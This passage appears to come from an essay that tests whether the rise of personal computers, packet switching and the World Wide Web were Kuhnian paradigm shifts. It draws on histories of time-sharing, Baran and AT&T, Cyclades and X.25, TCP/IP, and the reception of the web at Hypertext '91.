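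Hardware sales are also an imperfect measure of use. Revenue from transaction-processing software, which IBM links closely to the number of mainframes its customers have installed, rose 9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 even as hardware sales fell. This evidence shows that some organisations still choose mainframes for current work, but not that new organisations are taking them up or that mainframes do a large share of the world's computing. IBM's engineers are still designing new models, so the mainframe is not just a tool left over from earlier research, as Newton's mechanics was after Einstein.

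Central computing has also returned in another form. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power by the hour from its own data centres, a service now known as cloud computing. Time-sharing companies sold a similar service in the 1960s, giving customers with terminals the use of a distant computer. In 1961 John McCarthy, an early advocate of time-sharing at MIT, suggested that computing might become a public utility like the telephone system. Cloud computing also depends on virtual machines (the last row of the table), which let many customers share hardware without seeing one another's work.

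Cloud computing is only a partial return to the mainframe. A cloud data centre contains thousands of fairly ordinary servers, many with processors descended from the IBM PC's, and the customer's own device is a capable computer too. People also expect an immediate response, which they did not expect from a batch system. But if computing can move out of the central machine room and back again as costs change, the computer's location was probably never fundamental to anyone's framework.

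### Whose time matters

The best argument for a paradigm shift is that the standards for judging computing changed. In the batch era, a computer was considered well run if it was never idle. By the late 1980s, people thought nothing of leaving a computer idle all night, and reviewers judged programs by how quickly someone could learn them. Computers had changed from equipment for an organisation into something one person used directly. Software designers deliberately used processor time for menus, windows and graphics to save the user trouble, which a computing centre in 1960 would have considered a waste.

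Prices alone explain much of this change. A $3,000 personal computer used for 2,000 hours a year over three years costs 50 cents an hour, compared with $360 an hour for the 7090. A manager applying the same standard in both years, the lowest combined cost of people and machines, would have chosen batch processing in 1960 and personal computers in 1985.

Still, some people valued the user's time before it was economical to do so. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, argued in 1960 that people and computers should work on problems together. He accepted that many people would have to share a computer's time, because computers were too expensive for one person to use alone. Two years later he joined ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he funded much of the early work on time-sharing. At Dartmouth, Kemeny and Kurtz opened their system in 1964 to students of every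 subject, including those who didn't want to become programmers. So the ideas that computers are for everyone and that people should use them interactively were already in practice more than ten years before the Altair.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, proposed in a 1962 report judging a computer system by how much it improved people's ability to deal with complex problems. In December 1968 he showed an audience in San Francisco a system that ran on a time-shared computer and had a mouse, on-screen editing and links between documents. He used it to work on a shared text with a colleague about thirty miles away.

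Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) then moved from shared computers to personal ones. Its Alto, built in 1973, gave each researcher a computer with a mouse and a screen that could display any image. Butler Lampson, one of the Alto's designers, had earlier helped write the time-sharing system for the kind of computer Engelbart used. People at PARC said the great thing about the Alto was that it didn't run faster at night. Time-shared computers did, because fewer people were using them then, so researchers who wanted a quick response had to stay up late. PARC valued a steady response for one person more than a fully occupied processor.

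The standards that people associate with the personal computer came from research on time-sharing, and the hobby machines fell well short of them. The Altair, which its owner operated by flipping switches, was a worse interactive computer than the time-sharing system Dartmouth students used in 1964.

The move to personal computers did involve a loss. Users of MIT's time-sharing system could send one another messages by 1965. People on the same system could also share files easily, and professional operators made the backups. Someone with a stand-alone personal computer gave all this up for control over the machine. This looks like Kuhn-loss, but a mild case, because people still valued messages and shared files and restored them as soon as they could connect their machines.

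### Demand, knowledge and the missing crisis

Kuhn's account suggests looking for trouble before the change, such as a growing number of problems that the old computers could not handle. In *Technology Push, Demand Pull And The Shaping Of Technological Paradigms*, van den Ende and Dolfsma (2002) examined what made each stage of computing possible by asking whether users would have adopted a technology earlier, at the prices of that earlier time, had it been available. If so, the demand already existed and new knowledge made the stage possible; if not, something must have changed in the users' own work.

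They concluded that growing demand was the main influence from 1900 to 1960. One of their cases is the Dutch effort to predict how dams would change the tides. Before engineers closed off the Zuiderzee, a large inlet of the North Sea, a team under the physicist H. A. Lorentz spent eight years on the predictions, including months of calculation by hand. Lorentz rejected a scale model as too expensive. By the 1950s, engineers planning larger and more complicated works were using scale models, electrical analogue computers and a digital computer as well as manual methods.

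By 1957 the Dutch statistical office was using far more punched-card tabulating machines, because the government wanted more statistics, and more accurate ones. Better value does not explain the growth. A year's rent for a machine rose from about a year and a half of an operator's salary in 1925 to four years' salary in 1957, and the machines' productivity rose only slightly more than their cost. Even the first electronic computers contained little new knowledge. John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert, who built the ENIAC, said in 1962 that most of what they had used had been available ten to fifteen years earlier.

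Van den Ende and Dolfsma argue that new knowledge, especially in microelectronics, was the main influence on computing from 1960 to 1990. They cite an estimate that the speed and memory a buyer got for a given price improved by about 20 per cent a year from 1951 to 1984, which compounds to a roughly 400-fold improvement. In their view, people would have bought minicomputers and personal computers earlier if these machines had been available at such prices. They describe the period after 1990 as depending on a different kind of knowledge, about how to connect computers with telecommunications.

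These findings suggest that anomalies had little to do with the change. Before 1960, the strain came from outside, from flood planners and ministries with more work to be done. Lorentz's methods had not failed, since his predictions came very close to the tides that followed, but the labour they took was a difficulty. After 1960, even this kind of strain was unnecessary, because a cheaper machine could be sold to people whose existing methods still worked. The nearest equivalent to Kuhn's anomalies is Constant's presumptive anomaly, since solid-state physics gave engineers good reason to expect much better computers.

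Van den Ende and Dolfsma dispute Dosi's view that new technological paradigms come mainly from advances in science and that demand only determines which of them are adopted. They have a good case for the years before 1960, although it rests largely on two Dutch examples, which they consider representative. Their thought experiment is less convincing for the personal computer. Almost anyone would accept a powerful machine at a low enough price, so the test may show "latent demand" for nearly anything that becomes cheap. It is also hard to say how many offices in 1960 would have wanted a computer for spreadsheets before anyone had written a spreadsheet program. But if they are right about latent demand, earlier users would have judged the new machines much as later users did, which is further evidence against a change in standards.

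### Changes of leader and changes of framework

The rise of the personal computer also made and ruined large companies, and people often treat this as evidence of a paradigm shift. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, studied thirty years of the industry and argued that the important competition was between platforms, not firms. A platform here is a set of compatible hardware and software that buyers and sellers build on. New platforms first served new kinds of customer, and only later competed with the established ones. Minicomputers, for example, started in laboratories and microcomputers with hobbyists. Bresnahan and Greenstein call this indirect entry, which is close to Christensen's disruptive innovation.

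A framework can change while the same company continues to lead the industry. When IBM introduced System/360 in 1964, it replaced several incompatible product lines with a single family of computers, so customers could move to a larger model and keep their programs. According to Bresnahan and colleagues, the managers of all IBM's existing computer lines opposed the plan. System/360 changed how engineers designed computers, because they now had to define what a program could rely on separately from the circuits of any one model. But IBM led the industry before System/360 and for decades afterward.

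The leader can also change while the framework stays the same. In 1986 Compaq, a Texas company that made copies of the IBM PC, began selling a computer with Intel's new 80386 processor before IBM did. Control of the PC's design was passing from IBM to Intel, Microsoft and the makers of compatible machines. But Compaq's engineers were working on the same design as IBM's, and the two companies' customers ran the same programs.

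Bresnahan and colleagues also reject the idea that IBM failed to understand personal computers. IBM had the necessary skills, recognised the opportunity fairly soon and set up a separate division that was very successful at first. The trouble was that its two businesses had to share IBM's reputation. Mainframe customers expected reliability and close attention, while buyers of personal computers wanted new models quickly and parts that worked with other firms' products. As more mainframe customers bought PCs, they began to see faults in the machines as a sign of wider problems at IBM. The mainframe managers also wanted a PC with proprietary standards that would help to sell mainframes. IBM eventually gave the older business control over the newer one, and lost its power to set the PC's standards.

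This was a conflict of interests between managers who understood each other well enough. It did not begin as a fight over lost mainframe sales, since the possibility that PCs might take customers from mainframes became clear only much later. DEC did not survive the decline of the minicomputer, and Compaq bought it in 1998. But Dave Cutler, one of DEC's best engineers, who had led work on its operating system VMS, had moved to Microsoft in 1988 to lead the development of Windows NT. There he carried on with much the same kind of work and used many of the same ideas. For the firms, then, the personal computer changed which of them led the industry.

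### Verdicts for the other groups

The hobbyists do not meet the criterion of prior consensus. Many came from amateur radio or electronics, and some were professional engineers, but as a group they had no shared framework for computing to give up. Clubs such as the Homebrew Computer Club, which first met in California in March 1975, helped create a new community with its own exemplars. Its members learned by copying one another's circuits and programs. In Kuhn's terms, this is closer to a field acquiring its first paradigm than to a revolution, although the hobbyists had borrowed most of what that paradigm contained.

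Computer architects did not go through a paradigm shift either. They had a strong consensus, and they learned to design for a single chip, where the number of transistors was the tightest limit. But they kept the stored-program computer, and as chips came to hold more transistors, they returned to mainframe designers' earlier solutions. Both groups meant the same thing by "virtual memory" and could compare their designs using the same measures, such as speed and cost.

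Data-processing departments did have to give up one important belief. In 1953 the computing pioneer Herbert Grosch proposed that to do a calculation ten times as cheaply, one needs a computer a hundred times as fast. By this rule, one machine with the power of a hundred small ones costs only as much as ten of them, so an organisation should buy the largest computer it can keep busy and share it. Mass-produced microprocessors made this poor advice for many kinds of work. The departments also lost control over who could use a computer, as managers bought their own and stopped waiting for the department to write their programs.

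That replacement was real but narrow. Grosch's rule was a claim about costs, which people could check against price lists without changing their concepts. The departments kept their mainframes for payrolls and accounts, along with their older programs and their concern for reliability, and added personal computers for other work. Humphreys's idea of an emplacement revolution better describes what happened in these departments, although he developed it for methods in science.

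The shift to interactive computing is the best candidate for a Kuhnian revolution. The researchers behind it started out when computing meant submitting a job and waiting for the result, and a good system was one that kept the processor busy. Within about ten years they were judging systems by how well a person could think while using one, and they had new problems to work on, such as how to share a processor fairly and how to point at something on a screen. This seems to meet Kuhn's criterion of changed standards. At PARC they even gave up sharing the processor, the central idea of time-sharing.

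The evidence that concepts changed is weaker. "Using a computer" came to mean something different, but a short demonstration could probably have explained the difference to a batch programmer, as Engelbart's 90-minute demonstration did to a large audience. Interactive computing also did not require anyone to think that batch processing was mistaken, and computing centres continued to use it for work that needed nobody at a terminal. The shift to interactive computing is therefore a borderline case. It also took place in a small research community between about 1960 and 1973, so even if it was a revolution, it was largely over before the first Altair went on sale.

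## Networked computing: from reserved circuits to packets

The researchers who built interactive computers soon wanted to link them over long distances, and they needed the telephone companies to do it. Unlike the early computer hobbyists, telephone engineers had a framework that their whole profession shared, and they built their networks around the reserved circuit. Computer researchers proposed packet switching instead, which Living Internet's *Packet Switching* calls "a radical paradigm shift". This claim deserves more attention than most because an established profession first rejected packet switching and later adopted it.

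### Reserving a line and sharing one

When someone makes a call on a traditional telephone network, the exchanges join a series of lines into a path between the two telephones. The path may be a pair of wires or a fixed share of a cable that carries many calls. The network reserves the path for the two callers until one hangs up, even while neither is speaking. Its capacity stays the same throughout the call, and its delay barely changes. If no line is free, the next caller gets a busy signal.

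Reserving a circuit suits conversation, but computers exchange data in short bursts. Lawrence Roberts, who led the building of an early packet network, estimated in 1978 that reserving a circuit for interactive data wasted at least 90 per cent of its capacity, according to an abstract reproduced by Foro Histórico de las Telecomunicaciones. Calls were also slow to set up. In an interview reposted in *Not Invented Here* (2019), the network theorist Leonard Kleinrock complained of spending 25 seconds dialling to send 50 milliseconds of data. Telephone companies generally charged for at least three minutes, according to History of Computer Communications, an online history.

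In packet switching, the sender's equipment cuts a message into short packets and adds a header with delivery information to each. A switch receives a whole packet, stores it briefly, reads the header and sends it on towards its destination. Packets from different users follow one another down the same line, so nobody occupies it while they have nothing to send.

Suppose a link carries 1 Mbit/s (a million bits a second), and each user needs 100 kbit/s, a tenth of that, but only 10 per cent of the time. With reserved circuits the link can serve 10 users, and on average only one of them is sending. With packets, 35 users can share it, because the link is overloaded only when 11 or more send at once. If they act independently, the probability that exactly *k* of them are sending is

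C(35, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(35 − *k*),

where C(35, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* users from 35. Adding up the results for every *k* from 11 to 35 gives about 0.0004. The link therefore serves three and a half times as many people and is overloaded about 0.04 per cent of the time. During an overload, packets wait in a queue, and if the queue fills up the switch discards some.

The University of Cambridge's *Computer Science Tripos Part IB* exam paper (2016) gives the figure for 40 users as 0.0015 and asks students why the assumptions behind it may fail. The assumption that users act independently is an obvious weak point, since everyone in an office may log in at nine o'clock.

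Telephone engineers were used to this kind of mathematics. Since the 1910s they had used the formulas of A. K. Erlang, a Danish mathematician, to work out how many lines an exchange needed so that few callers would find them all busy. Subscribers could share these lines because they were not all on the telephone at once. Packet switching went further by letting several calls in progress share the same line.

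### Baran's message blocks and AT&T

Paul Baran was an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. He wanted a command network that could survive a nuclear attack, so that neither superpower would feel it had to fire first. His design had no central exchange, and each switch was linked only to its neighbours. In 1960 he found that with about three times the minimum number of links, almost any switch that survived an attack could still reach the largest group of surviving switches. He described the work in *An Interview with Paul Baran* (O'Neill, 1990).

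A message might have to pass through many switches. AT&T, which had a monopoly on long-distance calls in the United States, never sent a call through more than five, because an analogue signal picks up noise and distortion at every stage. Baran proposed using digital signals, which equipment can restore at each stage. The signals would travel in blocks of 1,024 bits, and the switches would route each block separately.

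When Baran explained this to a room of AT&T engineers, one of the older men interrupted to ask whether he meant to open the switch at one end before the traffic had come out at the other side of the country. Baran said yes, and the man began, "Son, this is how a telephone works." Opening the switch on a telephone circuit cuts off the call, so Baran seemed to have made a beginner's mistake. In his design, a block that had left a switch no longer needed it, so the misunderstanding is good evidence of changed concepts.

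Baran got on better with AT&T's engineers once he had learned to talk in the part numbers of Western Electric, the company's manufacturing arm, but he didn't think AT&T ever took him seriously. Misunderstanding may not have been the only reason. After one exasperating session, AT&T's Jack Osterman told him that the network couldn't possibly work, and that if it did, the company would not "allow creation of a competitor to ourselves". Osterman evidently understood the proposal well enough to see it as a commercial threat. The digital specialists at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had no trouble following Baran either, so the conceptual gap was between him and the analogue engineers, not everyone at AT&T.

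The two sides also judged equipment differently. AT&T required anything new to work with everything already installed, so its engineers replaced parts one for one and left the basic design alone. While serving on a Defense Department committee, Baran asked why the military's message switches filled rooms. He learned that the switches stored a record of their traffic, apparently so that each office could prove it had correctly passed on a message that was later lost. Baran thought a fast enough network could do without the records.

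Baran was speaking in 1990, after his side had won, but documents from the time support the outline of his story. RAND published his reports in 1964, and RAND's *Recommendation to the Air Staff* (1965) proposed that the Air Force develop the network. A review committee approved it in 1966. The Defense Department's lawyers then assigned the work to an agency that, in his view, knew nothing about digital technology. He and a friend who helped decide the department's communications funding agreed that it was better to build nothing than to let the agency botch it. AT&T's opposition had delayed the project for years, but this decision finally stopped it.

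### Davies, Roberts and the ARPANET

Donald Davies, of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, arrived at nearly the same design independently. In *Interview of Donald Davies* (Pelkey, 2010), he said his involvement began with a 1965 trip to a conference in New York, when everyone was talking about time-sharing at MIT. According to *UK role in Packet Switching*, he also knew how telegraph networks forwarded whole messages, and he proposed cutting messages into standard-size packets. Packet switching shares a line much as time-sharing shares a processor, so for Davies packets extended an idea that computer researchers already accepted.

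Roberts also came to the problem from time-sharing. In the mid-1960s he and Thomas Marill connected two time-shared computers by telephone. Roberts (1995), in *The ARPANET & Computer Networks*, recalls that the computers could easily run each other's programs, but that dialled calls were too slow and unreliable to be useful. He then moved to ARPA, the defence research agency, and planned a network to link its researchers' computers.

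By December 1969 the ARPANET connected four sites over leased 50 kbit/s lines. A minicomputer at each site divided data into packets of up to 1,024 bits, the size of Baran's blocks, and sent each packet along whichever free line then offered the fastest route. The next minicomputer acknowledged the packet and routed it onward in the same way.

Roberts recalled communications engineers reacting to his early talks with "considerable anger and hostility". They predicted that the switches would run out of room for waiting packets. When the network worked, they said nobody could afford one without a government subsidy. Roberts thought they were defending the basic assumptions that traffic behaves like voice and that computing is expensive.

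An engineer who rejected packet switching in 1962 because of its cost was right at the time, according to Roberts's figures. Packet switching uses extra computing to save line capacity, and when Roberts compared the costs in 1974, he concluded that it had become cheaper than circuits for data only in about 1969. He later put the date for voice at 1978. The falling price of computing was a presumptive anomaly, since it implied that circuits would become the worse choice for data while they still worked well. But telephone engineers had no crisis, and Baran himself said that AT&T was providing the best telephone service in the world.

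### Datagrams and virtual circuits

By the early 1970s some telephone companies had accepted packet switching, and the debate shifted to how a network should handle packets. It was most heated in France, where two publicly funded teams built rival networks.

Louis Pouzin led Cyclades, a research network. Russell and Schafer's *In the Shadow of ARPANET and Internet* places it in the context of French leaders' anxiety in the 1960s about falling behind the United States in computing. Cyclades carried datagrams, which are packets that each contain a full address. The switches handled each datagram separately and kept no record of which ones belonged together. Datagrams may arrive out of order or not at all, so the computers at the two ends, called hosts, have to sort them and request any that are missing. Pouzin drew on Davies's simulations and his own taste. He saw no need for two layers of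 end-to-end control when one would do, explaining, "I like things simple," in a recollection quoted by History of Computer Communications.

Rémi Després worked at the research centre of the PTT, the French postal and telephone authority. He designed an experimental network and then Transpac, a public service that opened in 1978. Both networks used virtual circuits. Setting up a connection fixes a route and gives the connection a short number, which later packets carry instead of an address. Different users' packets still share the lines, but the switches keep each connection's packets in order and can slow down a sender when the receiver falls behind.

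| | Telephone circuit | Virtual circuit | Datagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside in advance | A fixed share of every line on the path | An entry in each switch, and often some memory | Nothing |
| Label on the data | None, because the path identifies the call | A short connection number | Full addresses |
| Who deals with losses | The callers, by asking each other to repeat | Mainly the network operator | The hosts |
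| Effect of too much traffic | New callers get a busy signal | Senders have to slow down | Packets wait or disappear |

Després gave his reasons in *An Interview with Rémi Després* (Schafer, 2012). Most packets at the time contained only a few useful characters, so long addresses were wasteful. Each Cyclades datagram needed two three-byte addresses, so a packet with four characters of data would carry six bytes of addresses, compared with two bytes for a connection number. Roberts's commercial network, Telenet, saved about 30 per cent when it replaced datagrams with virtual circuits internally.

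*History from 1960s to 2025 (ARPANET to TCP)*, a post to an internet history mailing list, argues that the main advantage of datagrams was sharing resources as needed, whereas the virtual circuits of the time reserved memory for each connection. It cites Peter Denning's 1968 finding that a shared pool of memory can be at least a thousand times smaller than memory divided up in advance. Supporters of datagrams and supporters of virtual circuits could check each other's calculations, and which design was cheaper depended on the relative prices of lines and memory.

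But Després and Pouzin disagreed about what made a network good. Després was designing a commercial service whose customers would pay for the data it delivered, so he wanted a network that never lost data unless the hardware failed. He said he could not have sold a best-effort network. IBM told him that it would connect its computers to a public network with virtual circuits but not to one with datagrams. Pouzin accepted a network that sometimes dropped packets as long as the hosts could recover them. Their standards differed, so they could have agreed on exactly how many packets a network lost and still disagreed about whether the loss mattered.

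Després rejects the common description of the dispute as telephone engineers against computer scientists. He had a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and had written a compiler and an operating system. Roberts, who had built the ARPANET, also chose to offer his customers virtual circuits. The two camps had little trouble understanding each other. Després and a Canadian engineer whose company favoured a design based largely on datagrams sketched a compromise in one evening. With some changes, it became X.25, the standard for public packet networks that the telephone authorities adopted in March 1976. *An overall network architecture suitable for implementation* (1978) proposed a single design that would work with either virtual circuits or datagrams.

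Much of the conflict was over who would control the network. According to *Technology Quarterly* (2013), engineers at Europe's state telephone companies distrusted Cyclades and disliked the way it took intelligence out of the network. They also had a business reason to oppose it, since a company that only carries datagrams has less to sell. Cyclades had closed by 1979. Després denies that the PTT caused its closure. In his account, the PTT declined to give Cyclades eight million francs' worth of lines while Pouzin was telling conferences that the PTT was doing everything wrong.

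### Who is responsible for errors

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) made the best-known case for leaving error handling to the hosts. It argued that some functions need knowledge that only the programs at the two ends have, so a network cannot perform them completely by itself.

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer to another. A fault on the line, a bad disk, a memory error or a software mistake at either end may damage the data. A perfect network would remove only the first of these risks. To be safe, the program has to read back the finished copy, calculate a checksum (a short number that depends on the contents), compare it with the original's checksum, and start again if the two differ. This check also catches errors introduced by the network.

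Programmers at MIT assumed that their network was reliable because it checked every packet on each line between gateways, the computers that joined one local network to another. But nothing checked the data while a gateway copied it within its own memory, and a fault in one gateway swapped two neighbouring bytes there about once in every million bytes. Over time the fault corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

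Saltzer and colleagues still saw a reason for networks to repair common errors. Suppose a network loses one packet in a hundred, and a program resends the whole file if any packet is missing. A file of 100 packets has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of arriving complete, and a file of 1,000 packets has a chance of about one in 23,000. Repairing errors within the network therefore saves time, but it does not replace the final check.

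In a live conversation, a pause to resend a damaged packet is worse than the damage, and a listener who misses a word can ask for it again. A reliable network for calls therefore delivers sound steadily, even if it is slightly damaged, while a reliable network for files delivers an exact copy, even if it is late. Telephone engineers had built very good networks for calls. They had also used end-to-end reasoning. Saltzer and colleagues cite a 1964 account of an electronic telephone exchange whose designers thought a single lost call was not worth recovering, since the caller would probably dial again. Applying the same reasoning to a data service they charged for was a different decision, however.

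### TCP/IP and the OSI standards

The internet's designers found a way to build a reliable connection out of unreliable datagrams. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn, two American researchers who had followed Cyclades closely, presented the first version of their Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) in September 1973. According to the Computer History Museum's *Louis Pouzin*, it was based on connections, and the version that ARPA deployed in 1983 had added datagrams. In this version, called TCP/IP, the Internet Protocol (IP) carries datagrams from one network to the next without guaranteeing that they arrive or stay in order. TCP, which runs on the hosts, numbers the data, acknowledges what arrives and resends what doesn't, so a program receives everything in order, much as it would over a virtual circuit. *Comments on Packet Radio*, another mailing-list post, describes this as moving the virtual circuit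 out of the switches.

TCP gave the word "connection" a different meaning from the one telephone engineers used. On a circuit, a connection is a path, and breaking the path ends the connection. A TCP connection is a record that two hosts keep of what they have sent each other. Packets can change route partway through, and the switches need not keep any record of the connection. The question AT&T's engineer asked Baran makes no sense under this definition.

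TCP/IP's official rival was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of standards that international bodies began drawing up in the late 1970s. According to the Computer History Museum, former members of Pouzin's team were key figures on the OSI side, so the contest was not just the old one between telephones and computers. OSI's designers argued among themselves over datagrams and virtual circuits, and according to the post that cites Denning, that battle distorted their work. Both sets of standards used packets and divided the work into layers, so TCP/IP's win in the late 1980s was a victory for one design within a shared framework. Engineers who switched to it from OSI could carry on solving much the same problems.

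X.25 networks stayed in use long after this, and Transpac's X.25 service ran until 2012. Després says that the early internet reached remote countries over X.25 networks, and that email and the web would have worked just as well on virtual circuits.

### What packet switching gave up

Early packet networks did not guarantee the capacity and steady delay that a circuit did, which was a Kuhn-loss for voice. A switch has to receive a whole packet before passing it on. At 50 kbit/s, a packet of 1,024 bits takes about 20 milliseconds to send, so five lines in a row add about 100 milliseconds even without queues. According to Roberts, as little as 20 milliseconds of delay can make the echo on an analogue telephone sound bad.

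Most of the improvement since then has come from faster lines. At 1.5 Mbit/s, the same five stages take less than four milliseconds. Cheap capacity also made overloads less common, and Després describes the internet as "an oversized network" whose queues rarely overflow.

Engineers also restored some guarantees deliberately. Telephone engineers developed asynchronous transfer mode (ATM), which sent small packets over virtual circuits and was designed to carry both calls and data. A later internet protocol, RSVP, lets a host request reserved capacity from the switches along a route, which *Packet switched* describes as creating virtual circuits on top of datagram networks. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, counts such service guarantees among the developments that have challenged the end-to-end arguments. The guarantees work best inside a network that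 one organisation controls. An ordinary call over the public internet still has no reserved path, so the sound may break up at busy times.

### How far the telephone circuit has gone

Roberts's essay, which is dated 1995 but refers to 1985 as the present, predicted that the whole telephone system would convert to packets by 2000. The conversion has taken much longer. Deutsche Telekom had moved nearly all its German customers by about 2020, and Japan's NTT finished replacing its circuit switches with an internet-based core in January 2025. In Britain, BT postponed the closure of its old network in 2024, moving the date from December 2025 to January 2027, partly to protect people who rely on alarms connected to their telephone lines. Orange plans to keep closing France's copper lines until 2030, and AT&T aims to retire most of its own by the end of 2029. Closing copper lines is not quite the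 same as ending circuit switching, because a call from an old telephone may travel as packets for most of its journey.

By December 2026, the shutdown was well advanced but not complete. The decades of overlap do not rule out a revolution, because telephone engineers, unlike mainframe designers, have stopped developing the old system. Fourth-generation mobile networks, introduced around 2010, have no circuit switching and carry calls as packets.

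### Verdicts for telephone engineering and computer science

The change narrowly qualifies as a paradigm shift in telephone engineering. The profession had a strong consensus, and it gave up the reserved path on which it had built its networks. Its standards also changed. Engineers who had insisted on a fixed share of every line came to accept a high probability of good service and to leave much of the error correction to equipment they did not control.

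The evidence that concepts changed is the weakest part of the case. "Connection" acquired a new meaning, and the analogue engineers' reaction to Baran looks like the partial misunderstanding that Kuhn described. But much of the evidence for that reaction comes from Baran and Roberts, who were on the winning side. AT&T's digital specialists understood the proposal, its managers had a commercial motive for resisting it, and cost comparisons could settle part of the argument. Giving these points more weight would make the case borderline, because standards changed but it is doubtful that concepts did.

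Computer science did not go through a paradigm shift, because it had no shared framework for networks that packet switching could replace. Roberts wrote that the people who proposed packet switching came from computing and "did not need to change lots of prior concepts". They kept their computers and operating systems, and applied the existing idea of time-sharing to communication lines. They gained a new speciality, which in Kuhn's terms had acquired its first paradigm. Its exemplars were the ARPANET and TCP/IP, and its puzzles included routing and congestion.

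## The web and open source

By the late 1980s the internet could carry a file from one continent to another, but finding and reading it was often harder. Each information system had its own commands, document formats and way of naming things. The World Wide Web gave people a single way to use them all, and within a few years writers on technology were calling it a paradigm shift. Others later said the same of open source software, which runs much of the web.

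### Addresses, a protocol and a page format

The web began at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. People typically stayed about two years, and much of what they knew was lost when they left. *Information Management* (1989), by Tim Berners-Lee, a British programmer there, proposed addressing this with a hypertext system, in which readers follow links from one document to another. He and a colleague, Robert Cailliau, then proposed in *WorldWideWeb* (1990) a single way to read CERN's reports, notes, databases and on-line help, starting with equipment the laboratory already had.

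Their system added three conventions to the existing internet. Every document got an address in a standard form, now called a URL. A protocol called HTTP let one computer request a document from another by its address. A format called HTML marked which parts of a page were headings, paragraphs and links.

When a reader clicks a link, the browser splits the link's address in two. The first part names a computer, which the browser looks up in the internet's existing directory of names. The browser then opens a TCP connection to that computer and sends the second part of the address. The server there finds the page and sends it back. In 1991, the server then closed the connection and kept no memory of the exchange.

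Addresses could also point to documents on older systems, and a server could turn a database record or a news article into hypertext on request. Paul Jones of the University of North Carolina, an early user of the software, recalls in ibiblio's *Accept no substitutes* that when he searched a database in the next room, his request went to a CERN computer in Switzerland. That computer passed the request on to the database in North Carolina, turned the results into a web page and sent it back to him.

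Berners-Lee announced the software publicly on 6 August 1991. According to MacManus's *1991*, about a dozen institutions were putting information on the web by the end of that year. Berners-Lee (1996) reported in *The World Wide Web* that the load on the first server then grew tenfold a year for three years.

### What hypertext researchers wanted

Ted Nelson coined the word "hypertext" in 1965, and by 1987 the field had its own conference. Researchers usually stored links separately from the documents, in a database that recorded both ends of each link. The system could therefore show readers which documents linked to the one they were reading, and it could prevent broken links. In the Dexter model, a description of hypertext systems presented at a 1990 workshop held by the US standards agency NIST, deleting a document meant deleting every link to it.

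Many researchers also wanted typed links, which record how two documents are related, for example that one contradicts the other. Frank Halasz, who had helped develop the NoteCards system at Xerox PARC, made them part of the definition of hypermedia in *Reflections on NoteCards*. He also wanted systems to manage versions, so that people could return to earlier states of a document or try out alternatives.

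The researchers agreed less than this suggests. Anderson and Millard (2023) note in *Seven Hypertexts* that an early survey had sorted the field's systems into four groups with different purposes. At the Hypertext '91 conference in San Antonio, Texas, Halasz pointed to SuperBook, a system that had no links and relied on searching. One of the accepted papers used one-way links. Halasz conceded that hardly anyone had published on versions since 1986, and that Boeing's list of what its engineers needed from hypertext did not mention them. Most researchers did assume, however, that a hypertext system should manage its own structure, whichever features it used to do so.

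There was some discontent too. In *Hypertext '91*, a report on the conference, Hardman (1992) records Halasz asking why hypertext wasn't "selling like hotcakes". Members of one panel could not name a documented case in which it had saved anyone time or money. Halasz challenged the field to handle 10,000 documents, when his own group's latest system let people browse about 1,500 objects. But these worries were about customers and size, and nobody seems to have concluded that managed links were the problem.

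### The reception at Hypertext '91

Reviewers rejected the paper that Berners-Lee and his colleagues submitted to the conference. One reviewer, Mark Frisse, thought the design would not scale and that broken links would produce a "spaghetti bowl of gotos", according to an Internet Archive description that Raghav Agrawal quotes in an online post. A "goto" instruction makes a program jump to another place, and programmers blamed it for making code hard to follow. Better Posters' *Posters can change the world* notes that Frisse later explained why he was happy to have been wrong.

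The organisers offered a demonstration instead, but without an internet connection at the venue, it left out the web's main advantage. The opening page, CERN's *The World Wide Web (W3)*, carried an apology that visitors would see only the hypertext on an optical disk and not the information "across the world".

MacManus quotes Cailliau's later verdict that the hypertext community "was not impressed". Hardman's report suggests that many people may hardly have noticed the web's demonstration. There were 575 participants and 21 demonstrations, which were held in the evenings after full days of talks, and Hardman had the energy to see only six. The report's entry for the web's demonstration refers readers to a summary of its flier.

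Some experts had looked at the web and disliked it. Before Berners-Lee visited North Carolina, Jones telephoned a nearby computer science department and spoke to someone whose group had a rival system and a licensing partner. This person listed six faults. The links went only one way. The servers did not communicate with one another, had no hubs and retained no information from one request to the next. HTML misused SGML, the document standard it resembled. The person also said the web had no value because Berners-Lee was giving it away.

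Except for the last, these complaints mostly described the design accurately. *An Alternative Architecture for Distributed Hypertext*, the draft of a conference paper by Berners-Lee, Cailliau and colleagues, explained that each page contained its own links and that there was no central database. It said that moving a document would break the links to it, but that a link database would have the same problem once it was spread over many computers.

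Suppose a million pages on 50,000 servers link to one page. If every link has to work in both directions, that page's server must keep a million entries, and moving the page means getting 50,000 other servers to update theirs. Some will be switched off, and the owners of others will ignore the request. On the web, links work in only one direction, so an author can move the page without asking anyone, though the million links to it stop working. Anyone can also link to a page without its author's agreement or knowledge. Berners-Lee later called giving up the link database the main compromise in the design, and said it allowed the web to grow.

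The argument continued after the web had become popular. In September 1994 Frank Kappe of Graz University of Technology gave a seminar at CERN entitled "Hyper-G : Better than WWW". Hyper-G was a networked hypertext system that kept its two-way links consistent. Carpenter (2016), in *The Rise and Fall of the Gopher Protocol*, recalls Berners-Lee answering that nobody could deploy such a system on a large scale. Later in 1994 Hermann Maurer, who led the Hyper-G project, gave "a clear: 'NO'" in print to the question of whether the web was the answer everyone had been waiting for.

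### What the web gave up

| What researchers wanted | The web in its early years | Later substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Links that readers can follow from either end | A link works only from the page that contains it | Search engines collect links and work out which pages point to a given page |
| No broken links | Any link may break without warning | Programs check a site's links, and archives keep copies of lost pages |
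| Typed links | Almost all links are plain | Some databases on the web record the type of each relationship |
| Managed versions | A new copy of a page replaces the old one | Wikis keep the history of each page |

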